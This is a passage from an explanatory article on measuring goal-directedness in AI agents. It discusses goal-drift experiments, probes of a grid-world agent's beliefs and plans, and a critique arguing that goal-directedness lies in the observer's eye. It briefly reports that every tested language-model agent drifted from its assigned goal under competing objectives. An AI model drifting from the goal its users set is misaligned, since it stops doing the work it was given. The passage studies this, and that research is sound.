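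Persistence is separate from effort. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns as the context lengthened.

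### Looking inside the model

A model may also fail because it misjudges its situation. Arghal and colleagues' grid-world agent, GPT-OSS-20B, often collected useless keys. They tried to read the agent's beliefs by training a probe, a small neural network, to predict what each square of the grid contained from the agent's internal activity.

The probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares. It often misplaced the agent and the goal slightly, but on average put them within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on the map the probe decoded. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

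The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87 per cent, so the map is at best a rough picture of what the agent believed. Some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance. The match was weakest, at 37.4 per cent, in mazes with only one route to the goal, where fewer moves can count as optimal. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and goal made the maps fit better than the real grid, but it also made more moves count as correct.

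A second probe tested whether the agent's internal activity encoded plans. It predicted the agent's next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activity after the agent had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent from activity before reasoning and 25 per cent by chance. For sequences of five or more moves, the activity before reasoning was more informative. Reasoning seems to shift the model's internal activity from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the next move.

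Decoding information from an agent's internal activity does not show that the agent uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of this activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. The agent's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and replacing activity in one layer at the positions the probes read had no effect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* calls for interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store them.

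### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that an agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other. The same is true if the agent is a stone instead of a mouse, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives zero in all these cases, because every policy has the same expected utility. They object that zero is then the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That would be a serious fault in a measure of what the mouse wants, but it seems harmless if the score measures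 evidence, since behaviour that makes no difference to whether a goal is achieved provides no evidence about that goal.

Their argument about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or later. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for other food. But an observer can always describe the goal more precisely, so they have to decide when to stop.

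They also object that influence diagrams with one agent ignore how agents respond to each other. In their example, two mice move simultaneously and each observes the other's decision, which creates a cycle in the graph. But mice that move simultaneously can't see each other's current move, so the cycle should be drawn between their policies, which mechanised graphs allow. The practical objection remains, because calculating equilibria quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible decisions grows. An observer can avoid the calculation by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the first mouse's score then applies only when the second mouse follows that policy.

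Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal with too many different weights for a probe to recognise it. But classifying data points is a poor proxy for pursuing a goal, and they acknowledge that the type of probe may explain the failure. Arghal and colleagues did recover information about the goal's location by probing a single model's activity instead of comparing the weights of many.

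The score depends on the choice of variables, utilities and situations, as the mouse with the unreliable nose shows. But once two observers agree on these, they both calculate 0.19 for the 0.8 mouse, and either can check whether the goal predicts its next hundred moves. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to simulate many agents in realistic environments and watch for features such as persistence, without attributing goals to the agents. Researchers would still have to decide which behaviour counts as persistence and what the agent is persisting towards.
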